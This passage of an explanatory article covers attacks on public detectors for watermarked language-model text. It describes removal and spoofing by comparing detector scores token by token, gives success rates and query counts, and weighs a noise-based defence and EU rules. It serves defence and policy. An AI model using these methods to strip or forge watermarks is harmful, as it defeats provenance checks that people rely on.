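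An attacker can make this comparison at every step while building a text. Someone who wants to remove the watermark favours words that lower the score, and a forger favours words that raise it. The attacker nearly always has a choice. If five words would fit and half the vocabulary is green, the chance that all five are green is about 3%. The forger can also include many red words, because a robust watermark remains detectable despite them.

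This gives a forger more freedom than piggyback spoofing, since the text can come from the forger's own model. The forger also doesn't need to collect the many samples that stealing requires. Similar attacks on image watermarks are much older, and Pang and colleagues cite a 1998 analysis by Jean-Paul Linnartz and Marten van Dijk. Researchers already accepted that a public detector would be a weak point. The Carnegie Mellon team measured this weakness for text and proposed a defence.

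### What the attacks achieved

On Llama-2-7B, removal attacks succeeded on nearly all KGW texts and on 96% of Unigram and Exp texts. Spoofing attacks succeeded 98% of the time against KGW and Unigram and 85% against Exp. The attacks took about 1.5 to 3 detector queries per token, so a 200-token text needed at most about 600 queries.

Removing the KGW watermark left a median z-score of 1.43, far below the threshold of 4. Perplexity was 6.17, compared with 6.28 for the watermarked text, so the attack barely affected quality by that measure. The attack assumed that the provider shows customers the model's most likely next words, as OpenAI's service for developers did at the time.

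Results varied more on the smaller model, OPT-1.3B. Spoofing worked at least 93% of the time, but removal succeeded for only 77% of Unigram texts and 86% of Exp texts. Those gaps are too large to be due to chance in a sample of 500. Basing KGW's green lists on four preceding tokens instead of one, which makes the watermark harder to steal, gave results consistent with the original ones.

All these figures apply to a detector that returns an exact score. A detector that returned only "yes" or "no" would reveal less per query, because most single-word changes would not change the answer. Pang and colleagues did not measure how much this would slow an attacker.

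### Noise that repeats

Their defence borrows from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any member of it. A statistician adds enough random noise that the published figure would look much the same with or without any one person's data. In the watermark version, the text takes the place of the group and each token the place of a person. A detector M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two texts x and x′ that differ in one token and any set S of possible results:

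Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, a result tells the attacker little about which of the two texts produced it.

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that replacing one token can move the score. For KGW with green lists based on h preceding tokens:

Δ = (h + 1) / √(γ(1 − γ)l)

With one preceding token, a half-green vocabulary and 200 tokens, the most that one token can change the score, Δ, is 2 / 7.07, or 0.28. Pang and colleagues add noise from a normal distribution with a scale proportional to σΔ, and settled on σ = 4. If the standard deviation is exactly σΔ, it is about 1.13. Because both scores are noisy, an attacker comparing two texts that differ by the full 0.28 would see the better one score higher only about 57% of the time.

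The detector computes the noise from the text and a secret key, using a function whose output looks random to anyone without that key. The same text always gets the same noise, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. If the noise were fresh for every query, an attacker could submit the same text 100 times and average the scores, which would cut the standard deviation of the noise from 1.13 to 0.11. Fixed noise also means that two editors who check the same article will get the same answer. But if the noise causes a wrong answer for an honest writer's text, every repeat check will give that same wrong answer.

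For KGW on Llama-2-7B, the noise reduced spoofing from 98% to 0%, while the detector's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.2%. Across all three watermarks and both models, spoofing fell to around 20% or less. The team chose the noise level that gave the best protection while lowering accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

Even a one-point loss of accuracy can be serious, because accuracy combines missed watermarks with false alarms, which matter very differently to someone facing an accusation. With a threshold of 4, noise with a standard deviation of 1.13 would raise the theoretical rate of false alarms for 200-token texts from about 3 to about 400 per 100,000. Raising the threshold to about 6 would restore the original rate, but the detector would then miss the earlier example text, which scored 5.9, about half the time. Longer texts are less affected because the noise shrinks as the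 text grows, and at 800 tokens its standard deviation would be half as large.

### What the noise leaves open

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that noise protects much less against removal than against forgery. A forger needs many more green words than chance would supply, and noisy comparisons no longer provide them. Someone removing a watermark only has to avoid that surplus, and choosing almost at random among plausible words still achieves this fairly often, so the team left a stronger defence to future work.

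The noise is also tuned to changes of a single token. An attacker who replaces several at once can produce a difference large enough to detect despite the noise, though the team expects this to take many more queries. The spoofing rates of 0% and 20% come from rerunning the original attack, which does not adapt to the noise, and a forger who adapted to it would probably succeed more often.

The formal guarantee covers only a pair of queries whose texts differ in one token, and the paper gives no guarantee for a whole session of queries. Protection under differential privacy weakens as results accumulate, because each new text brings new noise. At σ = 4, one score separates two neighbouring texts by at most a quarter of a standard deviation. In the worst case, 600 scores that all depended on the same token could together separate them by about six standard deviations, which would leave very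 little doubt about which text was which. The attack in the study spreads its queries over many tokens and learns less about each, so this worst case limits the formal guarantee but does not predict the attack's success rate.

For these reasons, the study's third guideline recommends combining the noise defence with anomaly detection, limits on query rates and identity checks, which together "can help to make public detection more feasible in practice". Rate limits could hinder a forger, who may send 600 queries for a single page, while still letting a teacher check 30 essays with 30 queries. Identity checks make it harder to spread queries over many accounts, and anomaly detection could pick out hundreds of submissions that differ by only a word or two. The team did not test these measures against detector attacks.

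### The EU's rules for text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. According to the European Commission, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with a transitional period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

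The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out the practical detail. Independent experts drafted it, and companies can choose whether to sign it. Signatories must watermark plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, unless it is shorter than 200 tokens. The drafters judged that current methods often lack even basic reliability below this length, and they expect the threshold to fall as the methods improve. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Uuk (2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that 200 tokens is roughly 150 words and that major providers had discussed the figure.

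Signatories must also offer a free detector. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. Signatories must normally give the general public access to the detector if the public may see the system's output.

As an exception, a signatory may limit the detector for plain text to verified experts with a legitimate need, because text watermarks are less reliable and may give misleading results. These experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations. The restriction must end once better detectors have become the state of the art. A separate provision of the Code gives much the same groups free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests".

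### Watermarks and detectors in use

Anthropic now watermarks text from its Claude models worldwide. It says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and which Pang and colleagues did not test. Like Exp, it changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between likely words, which it derives from a key and the few preceding words. Anthropic describes detection as estimating how likely it is that Claude was involved, so the underlying test produces a graded result. If the detector showed that result to users, an attacker could use it to compare texts.

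In December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that support the watermark, although certain developer settings can make it unreliable on six older ones. The text detector is in private preview. Organisations of the kinds named in the Code and selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output can apply to use it. Anthropic plans to widen access.

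OpenAI has taken a narrower approach. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, it calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and opens its detector to researchers first. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the watermark, textGrain, is for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and that developers anywhere can choose to switch it on.

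OpenAI's figures help explain the caution. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. At that false positive rate, a university that checked 10,000 human-written essays would expect about 100 false alarms. Changing a quarter of the words lowers detection to 17%, so a student who wants to hide a text's origin hardly needs a detector to guide the edits. Restricting access to the detector does more to hinder forgers, who have to build up a watermark rather than weaken one.

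Google also uses SynthID for text in its Gemini models, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Google's public checking tool accepts images, video and audio but not pasted text, though the only evidence for this is a guide from Vappingo, a writing service. The European Commission also lists Meta, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Signing commits them to marking their output but does not show that they already watermark text.

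Both Anthropic and OpenAI are more open with media other than text. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a public tool that now covers images and audio. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* lets anyone check a file for signed metadata, but does not check text.

### Where the Code and the study part ways

Several of the Code's measures resemble the third guideline. Verifying expert users is a form of identity check. The Code encourages rate limits, and it requires signatories to control access to a detector when unrestricted use could compromise the watermark. They must also assess how well their systems resist malicious copying and removal.

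The Code's reason for limiting access to text detectors is different, however. It treats the limits as a temporary answer to unreliable results, whereas the attacks in the study exploit the score itself and are helped by a more precise one. Pang and colleagues' defence works by making the score less precise. A provider that opens its text detector to everyone once the technology has improved would still need noise or some other protection, and the Code does not mention adding noise to results.

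Unlimited requests are the clearest conflict. The sentence appears in a passage about fees, so it might mean only that these groups never have to pay, however much they use the detector. Read literally, it rules out the query caps that the study recommends, at least for those groups. They include a great many people, and one dishonest or hacked account at a university or newspaper would be enough for an attack.

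The Code's privacy rules complicate anomaly detection too. Signatories must delete a submitted text as soon as the check finishes, although they may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. A service looking for hundreds of near-identical submissions would have to recognise them without keeping copies, which may be possible but is harder than comparing the texts directly.

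A signatory may also release its detector as software that people run on their own computers. For watermarks like the three in the study, the software would have to contain the secret key, and the provider could not count or limit queries. A detector on the provider's servers, which the Code also allows, fits the study's advice much better. Public-key signatures like those of Fairoze and colleagues keep the secret key out of the software but are less robust.

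The Code lets detectors report what share of a text came from the model and where the AI made changes. Such detail could give an attacker more information than a single score. The drafters suggest giving different users different levels of detail, mainly to avoid confusing the public, but this would also make attacks harder.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a standard way of passing queries between companies. The Code requires safeguards against misuse but lets signatories design them. A company that receives a query through another service may not know who sent it, so the service that first receives the text may have to check identities and enforce any limits.
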